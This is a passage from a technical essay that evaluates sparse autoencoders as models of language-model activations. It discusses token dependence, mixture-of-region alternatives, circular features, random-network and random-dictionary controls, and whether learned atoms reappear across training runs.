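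Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, which would contradict a prior with constant sparsity. But $d_{\text{eff}}$ measures variety across texts, so it can rise without any single activation becoming denser. Suppose that texts open in one of ten ways and later branch into a thousand topics, and that each opening and each topic has its own perpendicular direction. Then $d_{\text{eff}}$ would rise from 10 to 1,000 even though every activation contained exactly one feature. The result shows that the distribution of activations changes along a text, but leaves open whether the number of active features grows.

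Their other main measurement was how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by earlier activations from the same text. With 500 earlier tokens, the share of variance was up to 80%. For comparison, a random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would contain about 22% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. Real activations do have preferred directions, so even activations from an unrelated text would explain more than 22%. The best combination of earlier activations is fitted to the activation being explained, so the 80% doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict later ones.

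Strong dependence between tokens is still hard to doubt, as one would expect from text. In an article about cats, a "cat" feature might be active at hundreds of tokens. But each activation could be a sum of only a few features, so sparsity at each token doesn't require independence between tokens.

Lubana and colleagues used this dependence in a model that splits each activation into two parts. An attention module predicts the first part from earlier tokens and can use any number of latents. The second part is the remainder, and only it has to be sparse. On web text, the model explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE. On stories and code, the two were within a percentage point of each other.

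The new model captured structure that SAEs missed. Its predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing component of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. However, dropping the independence assumption did not improve reconstruction. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deeper layers better than middle ones.

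### Features that persist after their latents switch off

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether this dependence also shows up in individual latents, using SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and on a small Pythia model. For each latent, they measured how far the activation extended along the latent's atom when the latent was active, and again some tokens later. If this measurement averages 0.5 over all text, 4.5 when the latent is active, and 1.5 ten tokens after that, the persistence at ten tokens is $(1.5 - 0.5)/(4.5 - 0.5) = 0.25$.

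Some persistence in the latents' readings is unavoidable, because words in the same sentence tend to be related. A control text was therefore made by joining sentences from different documents, which preserves continuity only within sentences. The readings faded more slowly in real documents than in the control, so the latents pick up information about the document as well as the sentence.

Luo and colleagues tested the fit more directly by taking an SAE's reconstruction of the activation at one token and adding a weighted contribution from the latents at an earlier token. This reduced the error on text that they had not used to choose the weights, but the improvement disappeared when the earlier latents came from shuffled documents.

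In the SAE's generative model, the error is noise independent of other tokens, so latents from earlier tokens should not predict it. At a lag of one token, the fitted weights were also mostly positive, so part of the error lay along atoms that were active on the previous token. One explanation is that a feature is still present but too weak to be among the 20 or so latents that the SAE can use per token. If so, more features are active at once than the SAE's sparsity setting allows.

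Luo and colleagues then gave each latent a memory that fades at a learned rate $\lambda_j$. At $\lambda_j = 0.9$ the memory halves in about 7 tokens, and at 0.99 in about 69. Most of the learned memories were short, and a few were long. Reading from the memory gives the decoder more nonzero values, so they also limited the decoder to 20 nonzero values per token. With that limit, reconstruction was within the range of standard SAEs. As with Lubana and colleagues' model, modeling time more realistically revealed slow features but did not clearly improve the fit at equal sparsity.

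### Why superposition would hide heavy tails

The simplest evidence of sparse structure in photographs was a kurtosis of 17.4 for differences between neighboring pixels. Kurtosis would be less useful for activations, because superposition mixes so many features together.

In the earlier example, there are a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 50 active on average. If the features are independent and equally strong, and each is uniformly distributed around zero when active, then each has a kurtosis of about 36,000. But a reading along a random direction adds small contributions from all million features. Sums of many independent terms like these are close to Gaussian, so the reading's kurtosis is only about 3.1.

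Even along a feature's own direction, activations would have a kurtosis of only about 3.7, close to the Gaussian value of 3. The feature is almost always off, so over all inputs the other features contribute about 244 times as much variance as it does. A kurtosis near 3 would therefore not rule out very sparse features. A high kurtosis would not establish them either, because activation vectors whose length varies from token to token have heavy tails in every direction, as image patches of varying contrast do.

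The latents of a fitted SAE are further from Gaussian, but this is partly due to the sparsity penalty, as it was for Olshausen and Field. How often latents are active is more informative, especially when it is often despite the penalty. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens and argues that they reflect real features rather than faulty training. A network may therefore have some features that are active much of the time.

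### Regions instead of global directions

The most serious statistical rival to the sparse model comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. Like Zoran and Weiss's model of image patches, it is a mixture of Gaussians. Each activation belongs to one of many regions, and within region $r$ it has the form

$$x = \mu_r + W_r z + \text{noise}$$

The center $\mu_r$ is the region's average activation. The columns of $W_r$ are a few directions in which activations vary inside that region, and $z$ contains their Gaussian-distributed coefficients. These directions depend on the region, unlike the atoms of a sparse dictionary, which are the same everywhere.

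Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with 10 local directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations computed on text from the Pile, a large text collection. One region in Llama centers on the word "National". One of its local directions promotes words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". Gemma's regions mostly corresponded to particular words, especially in the larger mixtures, while Llama's mostly corresponded to broader topics.

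The two models differ in how they represent combinations of features. Suppose a text can have any of 20 topics and any of 20 styles. A sparse dictionary can describe all 400 combinations with 40 atoms, two of them active at a time. A mixture needs up to 400 regions unless its local directions capture the styles. If features combine freely, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, the number of regions should quickly become impractically large.

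Shafran and colleagues measured the average squared error of the mixtures and of publicly available SAEs on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text.

| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

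Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but their figures show two layers where the largest mixture did better. The difference is small for Gemma, and for Llama it looks too large to be informative. In the Llama layer, replacing each activation with the nearest of 1,000 averages gave an error of 0.007, so this SAE probably failed for a reason unrelated to sparsity.

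That leaves two layers where the SAE was better and one close to a tie. The largest Gemma mixture also had more parameters, with about 811 million in its centers and directions, compared with about 302 million in the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents. But once an activation is assigned to a region, the mixture describes it with only ten coordinates.

### What better tools say about fit

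The mixtures did better in practical tests. One benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable, such as the continent where a city lies, and change the model's answer by changing that part. On three geographical variables, the mixtures scored 4 to 14 percentage points higher than SAEs. On a variable that tracks the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, they scored 15 points higher for Gemma and 5 for Llama.

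As a control, reported in the appendix, Shafran and colleagues repeated the test with a single region, one Gaussian with a few directions of variation. It matched the mixture on geography, so having many regions did not help there. On multiple choice it reached only about 35%, against 80% and 71% for the mixtures. The comparison with SAEs probably favored the mixtures, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's own training data but took the SAE scores from the benchmark's published results.

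The steering experiments compared moving activations toward the center of a region with adding an SAE atom. Another language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The mixtures' median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though the mixtures did poorly in one Llama layer.

None of this shows that the mixture is closer to the true distribution of activations. Telling the model what to write about steered it better than either method, and a prompt isn't a model of activations. Moving toward a center may work well because the center is an average of real activations, which leaves the network in a state similar to those it normally reaches. That would be a good reason to steer with centers even if the mixture's density between them were badly wrong.

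### The missing likelihood comparison

Held-out likelihood would test the fitted densities directly, as it did for image patches. Shafran and colleagues trained their mixtures by maximizing likelihood, so scoring new activations this way would take little extra work. But they compare the mixtures with SAEs only by squared error, and no published study seems to have scored sparse and mixture models of activations by held-out likelihood.

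In that comparison, the SAE's likelihood is harder to compute because it requires the kind of sum over latents that Berkes and colleagues had to estimate with a slow sampling method. Their image data had 36 dimensions, while the Gemma activations have 2,304 and the SAE has tens of thousands of latents. Researchers would also have to choose a noise distribution, because ordinary SAE training doesn't specify one.

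Description length is an approximation that takes less computation. It is the number of bits needed to send the model's summary of an activation and then the remaining error. The published errors for Gemma are enough to estimate it roughly, assuming that each coefficient takes 8 bits and that the error is Gaussian and has the same variance in every dimension.

- The mixture needs 15 bits to name one of 32,000 regions and 80 bits for ten coordinates, or 95 bits in total.
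- An SAE with 65,536 latents needs about 420 bits if 20 latents are active, and about 590 if 29 are. Most of this goes on saying which latents they are.
- In layer 6, the SAE's smaller error saves about 500 bits, because each dimension of the error takes about 0.22 bits less to send.

In layer 6, the SAE therefore gives the shorter description only if it uses fewer than about 29 latents per activation. In layer 18, the mixture gives the shorter description even if the SAE is extremely sparse, because the mixture's error is also slightly smaller. These numbers leave out the bits needed to send the models themselves, which count against the larger mixture, and errors that differ between dimensions could change the result. Still, squared error alone can't decide between the models, since it doesn't measure how much information each model uses to achieve it.

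### Days of the week on a circle

The sparse model also assumes that each feature has one direction. Days of the week are the best-known challenge to this assumption. To work out which day comes two days after Friday, a network could usefully place the seven days around a circle, so that moving forward a day is a rotation by about 51 degrees. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows such rings for days and months in the language model Mistral 7B. Moving an activation around a ring changes the model's probabilities for the names of days or months.

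A point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and both are usually nonzero, so the representation is dense within the plane of the circle. If the days of the week are seven fixed points on the circle, an SAE can still reconstruct them perfectly with seven atoms, one per day. Only one latent is active at a time, which fits the sparse prior, but the angles between the atoms, not the latents, then show that Monday is next to Tuesday.

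The problem grows if the feature varies continuously. If one signed latent may be active at a time, representing every point on a circle with an error of at most 10% of the radius takes 16 atoms, and an error of 1% takes 158. More generally, for a feature that fills $d$ dimensions and at most $k < d$ active atoms, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of atoms must be at least of order

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

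where $t$ is the feature's size and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Nearby points then have to use different atoms. Lubana and colleagues give the reason: a fixed set of $k$ atoms reaches only $k$ dimensions, so it can't follow a feature that varies in more.

Allowing $d$ active atoms removes this obstacle, but a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients can still favor extra atoms. With two perpendicular atoms, the penalty for a point of length 1 halfway between them is $1/\sqrt{2} + 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Adding an atom that points at it reduces the penalty to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for features spread evenly over all directions and a small enough penalty, adding such an atom always lowers the average loss. Their proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

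However, a ring does not prove that the network has a two-dimensional feature. In Prieto and colleagues' toy network, compression arranged the correlated months in a circle, although each month was a separate on-or-off feature. Moving around that circle would also raise the reading for one month and lower it for another, so Dalili and Mahdavi's interventions are consistent with either separate features or a two-dimensional one. A later layer that computes with the sine and cosine, as in Prieto and colleagues' clock-arithmetic network, would be better evidence of a two-dimensional feature.

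The two accounts imply different priors. If the months are twelve separate features, a prior with only one active at a time is right, and the circle reflects only how the network stores them. If the months are one feature with two coordinates, sparsity has to apply to whole planes or larger subspaces, so that few subspaces are active at once but the coordinates inside an active one are dense.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE on this second assumption, with groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral, the two main groups for month names accounted for 67% of the activity in the groups that respond to months, while the 12 main latents of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28% of the corresponding activity. The groups therefore represented the months much more compactly. On GPT-2, their method predicted the members of concept families more accurately from a few latents, but here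 too the more useful method fit less well, reconstructing activations less accurately.

### Error that more atoms may not remove

The standard SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma left 21% to 40% of the variance unexplained, depending on the type of SAE and the text. Researchers sometimes call this remainder dark matter. If it consists of rare features that have no atom yet, larger dictionaries should gradually remove it. Under two other explanations, much of it would remain even with larger dictionaries.

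If a feature fills 10 dimensions and only one atom can be active for it at a time, the exponent in Dalili and Mahdavi's bound is 9, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by $2^9 = 512$. With four active atoms, the exponent falls to 1.5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by less than three. The number of active atoms can therefore matter far more than the size of the dictionary.

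Dense variation would be even harder for an SAE to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes an activation that combines one stable direction with Gaussian variation spread over many others. If the stable part has length 1 and the rest has a typical length of 2, spread over 400 dimensions, the rest makes up 80% of the squared length, but its typical value in any one dimension is only 0.1. An SAE with one latent for each of these dimensions and a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the stable direction and discard nearly everything else.

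A larger dictionary hardly helps in this case. The best of 65,536 random atoms would capture about 5% of the squared length of the dense part, and the best of 655,360 would capture about 6%. Activations like these would violate the sparse prior, but the SAE would still have a clean, interpretable latent for the stable direction.

Plotting error against dictionary size, with the number of active latents held fixed, would help separate these explanations. If the error comes from missing rare features, it should keep falling as the dictionary grows to include them. If it comes from dense variation, it should level off well above zero, and if it comes from multi-dimensional features, the curve should be somewhere in between. The test might not fully separate them, since a very long tail of rare features could also produce a slow decline.

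### Two correct descriptions of one activation

Even a perfect fit could misrepresent what a network does. Suppose the network has 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", and only one is active at a time. Their directions all lie in a 50-dimensional space, which also has 50 mutually perpendicular directions for attributes such as size and furriness. The parts of the network that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while the parts that work out whether an animal might trigger allergies read the furriness direction.

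An activation for an elephant then has two complete descriptions:

$$x = w_{\text{elephant}} = \sum_{j=1}^{50} e_j\, u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the direction of attribute $j$ and $e_j$ is how much of that attribute an elephant has. If the elephant direction has length 1 and its attributes are equally strong, each $e_j$ has a magnitude of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. The elephant feature has the value 1 and the size feature about 0.14, and the network uses both.

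Suppose a sparse dictionary has all 1,050 correct directions. If every latent had its correct value, the animal atom would contribute $x$ and the attribute atoms would together contribute another $x$, so the reconstruction would be $2x$. Halving all the latents would fix the reconstruction but make every value wrong. The sparsity penalty is 1 for the elephant atom alone and $50/\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, for the 50 attributes together, so the SAE instead sets "elephant" to 1 and every attribute to 0.

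This reconstruction is exact and very sparse, and every atom matches a direction the network uses, but it is wrong about 50 of the 51 values. A researcher tracing the allergy calculation would find it connected to hundreds of separate animals, with no sign that it depends on furriness. A dictionary containing only the attributes would make that calculation look simple but make the facts about elephants look complicated.

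One objection is that the attributes are the real features here and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. The network cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes in this space, so a tiny, furry elephant would be hard to tell from some other animal. But if part of the network responds specifically to the elephant direction, leaving that direction out would also misdescribe the computation. The example is hypothetical, and it is unknown how often trained networks are arranged like this.

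Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations is likely to find features that explain the activations' statistics instead of features that the model uses in its computations. In the elephant example, even held-out likelihood would not help. It would be higher for a sparse dictionary of animals than for a dense description by attributes, because the animals occur one at a time, even though the network would be using the attributes.

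## Controls with noise, random networks and random dictionaries

A control repeats an analysis on data that lack the structure in question. If the result stays the same, it isn't evidence for that structure. Suppose 90% of the SAEs trained on a real network pass some test, and 85% of those trained on a network that has learned nothing pass. Passing then favors learned structure by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

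A control rules out only the alternative explanation it reproduces. ICA learned edge-shaped atoms from Zoran and Weiss's artificial patches, which contained edges but were not sums of independent sparse causes. Replacing images with noise removes the edges as well as any sparse causes, so a noise control cannot rule out that edges alone produce these atoms.

### Noise and scrambled photographs

Phase scrambling destroys the edges in a photograph but keeps the correlations between pixels. It splits the picture into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. Each wave keeps its strength, so the picture keeps its power spectrum. But each pixel is now a sum of many unrelated waves, which makes the patches close to Gaussian.

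If ICA were trained on such patches, whitening would remove the correlations and leave a Gaussian that is the same in every direction. Every rotation of the atoms would then have the same likelihood, and every latent would have a kurtosis of 3. The learned atoms would depend only on the random start and accidents of the sample, so they would look like noise and differ between runs. The same is true of white noise.

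Braun (2021), in *Lecture 15 Sparse coding 2020*, describes a related case in which artificial pictures are sums of Gabor patterns, small patches of waves that resemble the atoms ICA learns from photographs. The patterns have random positions, orientations and scales, and the pictures have Gaussian statistics and a natural power spectrum. Whitened photographs keep their edges, but these pictures have no visible edges even though they consist entirely of edge-like patterns. ICA could not recover the patterns because it needs their amounts to be non-Gaussian.

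Olshausen and Field built their test pictures by adding together parts in sparse amounts, with most amounts at or near zero. Their algorithm recovered the parts whether these were single pixels, gratings or overlapping Gabor patterns. Its output therefore depends on the data, and the edges it learns from photographs reflect structure in the photographs beyond pairwise correlations.

Heavy-tailed latents are much weaker evidence, because the sparsity penalty can produce them from Gaussian noise. Suppose the data are white Gaussian noise with variance 1 and the atoms are perpendicular. With the cost $(x-a)^2 + 2|a|$, the best latent is zero when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and otherwise it is $x$ moved 1 closer to zero. About 68% of the latents are then exactly zero, and the kurtosis of all the latents is about 12.

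Eichhorn and colleagues used a different kind of control, pairing real photographs with a random dictionary of randomly rotated atoms. The edge-shaped atoms learned by ICA did only slightly better. So the shape of the atoms depends on real structure in photographs, but may barely affect an overall score.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

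- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with Gaussian noise in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of a token's vector each time the token occurs.

The last version should fail, because its input no longer carries any information about the text.

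A second language model scored each latent by first writing a description of the text that activates it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and the version given noise as input scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the randomized networks about as well as those of the trained one.

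The size of the network matters. In the smallest Pythia model, the randomized versions did score lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also discuss 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

Latents from the trained and untrained models differed in kind even when their scores were similar. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, sports shoes or simulators. In the trained model, one responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

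In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy does not prove that latents are meaningful, since the version with noise as input had high entropy throughout. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Those latents are better evidence of learned features than the average score.

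### Structure passed on from the text

A random network may score well because it passes on structure already present in its input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum, $x = Da + \text{noise}$, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The output is

$$Wx = (WD)\,a + W\,\text{noise}$$

The latents $a$ are the same as before, and only the atoms have changed. So if a sparse dictionary fits the input, a corresponding one fits the output, even though the layer has learned nothing.

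Text has sparse structure even before a network is trained on it, because each position holds exactly one token. A random network still gives a token the same vector every time, and because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, a trace of that vector can survive into later layers. An SAE could therefore find a latent for "trainers" in those layers even if the network hasn't learned the word.

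Three of the results fit this explanation. Interpretability disappears when tokens no longer have consistent vectors, and latents in random networks mostly respond to single tokens. Finally, Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not a single symbol in the input, so a random network cannot produce it just by passing on a symbol.

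But inherited sparsity does not explain the whole result. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and passed the data through a small random network with a ReLU. As a control, they passed Gaussian noise through the same kind of network. An SAE needed far fewer active latents to represent the sparse inputs than the noise inputs. After the random network, the two were almost equally easy to represent sparsely, because the network had made even the noise look sparse. Vectors for whole words also became easier to represent after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from inherited sparsity and how much the random networks add.

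Structure inherited from the data would not be a problem for photographs, because the image assumption is a claim about the data. It matters for activations because a dictionary might describe the statistics of text accurately and reveal little about how the network represents it. A trained network also has to represent the text it reads, so some of the same dictionary could describe both the text and the network's representation of it. The random-network control shows that interpretability scores are not enough to distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show that the trained network lacks features of its own.

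### Random parts inside the dictionary

Another control keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) began with artificial activations, so that the true features were known. The researchers placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

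When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth type, an ordinary TopK SAE, found 99.9% of the features. When a few features were common and most were rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

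Such a poor dictionary can reconstruct so well because some features are much more common than others. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore ignore most of the features with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

The test is also unusually crowded. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the basis pursuit formula, $k\log(n/k)$, gives a width of about 102, almost exactly the width that Korznikov and colleagues used. In the earlier example with 50 active features, the formula gave only 495, while the layer had 4,096 dimensions. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, at least with equal frequencies, but the other three might do better in a less crowded layer.

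Real activations come without an answer key, so there the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the atoms keep their random starting directions while the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each atom can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that read the activation stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

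They trained these on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B over 500 million tokens. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could use a description of a latent to tell which passages activate it. Sparse probing tested how well the single best latent predicts a property such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing tested whether swapping latents could, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

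In the main comparison, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single restricted version achieved both the 0.69 for sparse probing and the 0.73 for causal editing, as the detailed results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma show.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
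|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAEs in probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder came close in editing but did badly at probing. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three random starts each. They explained more variance in all 30. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen and soft-frozen decoders "match" them overall, but the margins are uncomfortably small for tests that should detect learned features. In probing, where chance is 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

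The editing test also has a weakness. Its score averages how often the target changes with how often everything else stays the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. We can learn little about the dictionaries from the near-equal scores in those layers, because hardly any editing took place.

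### How random the baselines are

The frozen decoder's atoms are random, but its encoder is trained, so its latents are not random. Interpretability and probing scores both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Garg and colleagues also showed that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it, which makes a good probing score with random atoms less surprising. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability and probing, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

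The soft-frozen decoder is even less random. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an atom can stay near its start and still align with a feature about 30 times as strongly as a random direction typically would.

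Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random atom, but an atom can be useful for editing without pointing that closely at a feature. Their results suggest that the learned part of the direction matters. The editing score rose from 0.56 when the atoms could not move to 0.68 when they could turn by 18 degrees, 0.71 at 26 degrees and 0.73 at 37 degrees, though probing showed no such trend.

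These objections weaken the claim that random directions do as well as learned ones. But the tests are still inadequate, because two dictionaries with very different atoms can get nearly the same score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and their evidence supports that narrower conclusion.

### A defense based on steering

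Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They were responding to an earlier benchmark in which SAEs had steered language models poorly, not to Korznikov and colleagues' controls. They suspected that the poor results came partly from the labels that language models had written for the latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen's alternative uses posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics. A latent gets the label "baseball", for example, if it is active often enough in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best pairs of latents and labels from each site and tuned the steering strength for each pair. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, and another language model judged whether the generated text was fluent, followed the instruction and included the topic.

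With labels from several of the sites, the SAEs did about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and much better than the benchmark had reported. Asking the model to mention the topic still worked better. The SAEs' improvement is good evidence that the benchmark underestimated the best SAE latents. But the selection keeps only 50 pairs from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, so the result is weak evidence about the typical latent. The study also has no control with frozen dictionaries. If the same selection found equally good latents in a dictionary with random atoms, successful steering would not show that training had found the network's features.

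### Agreement between random starts

If the activations determine the directions an SAE finds, a second SAE with a different random start should find them too. Frozen dictionaries should fail this test completely. With two frozen decoders of 73,728 random atoms each, a typical atom's closest match in the other decoder would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Soft-frozen atoms would also fail, because even if two of them turned as far as possible toward the same feature from unrelated starts, their cosine would be only 0.36.

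Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. All runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity to some atom in that run was at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion that also requires the encoder weights to match.

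On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable atoms matter less to the network. Their latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents also tended to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

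However, unstable atoms are more than noise. They occupy fewer effective dimensions than stable atoms, roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions against 80%, and they span nearly the same subspace from one run to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 features, 80 had directions of their own and 20 shared a single plane. Different runs agreed almost perfectly on the 80, but atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Training could recover the plane, but the directions it found there depended on the starting point.

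This plausibly explains the unstable atoms in GPT-2, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains all of them. A shared subspace is weaker evidence than shared atoms. Any subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains about 60% of the squared length of a random vector, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance. Identifiability theorems don't apply to the artificial example, since 20 directions in one plane can't be linearly independent.

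Agreement between SAEs passed the control that interpretability scores had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomized GPT-2's weights, the SAEs' descriptions could still score highly, but the group of atoms that recurred across runs collapsed. Training GPT-2 must therefore have given its activations structure that different SAEs can find. The collapse is also a problem for the idea that random networks simply pass on the sparsity of text, because atoms for common tokens should then reappear in every run. Perhaps they don't because too little of each token's vector survives to the layer tested.

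Stable atoms can still be wrong, because a flaw in the training method can lead every run to the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together. The share of stable atoms also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an absolute-value penalty had 81% stable atoms and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Choosing an SAE for agreement alone would therefore mean accepting a less accurate reconstruction.

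### The repeatability of image dictionaries

Vision researchers have usually judged a dictionary's repeatability by the kind of atoms it learns. Image dictionaries are highly repeatable by that standard. Sparse coding, ICA, and Sinz and Bethge's model with shared contrast all learn small, oriented edges from photographs, including from random initializations. Lewicki and Olshausen found that larger dictionaries cover positions, orientations and scales more densely.

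This standard is weaker than the one for SAEs, which requires the same individual atoms to return. An image dictionary could fail that test for a harmless reason. For example, an edge-like atom might have a light bar and a dark bar, each 3 pixels wide, so its pattern repeats every 6 pixels. Moving it sideways by one pixel shifts it by a sixth of a cycle, and its cosine with the original falls to about 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues' rule would count the two atoms as different, although a photograph gives little reason to prefer either position.

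Image atoms are pictures, so anyone can see that these two atoms are the same edge in slightly different places. Two atoms from different SAEs with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are harder to judge. They might be variants of one feature that changes continuously, as an edge does when it moves, or represent different properties of the text. To decide, researchers would need to know how the network's features vary, which is part of what they are using the dictionaries to learn.
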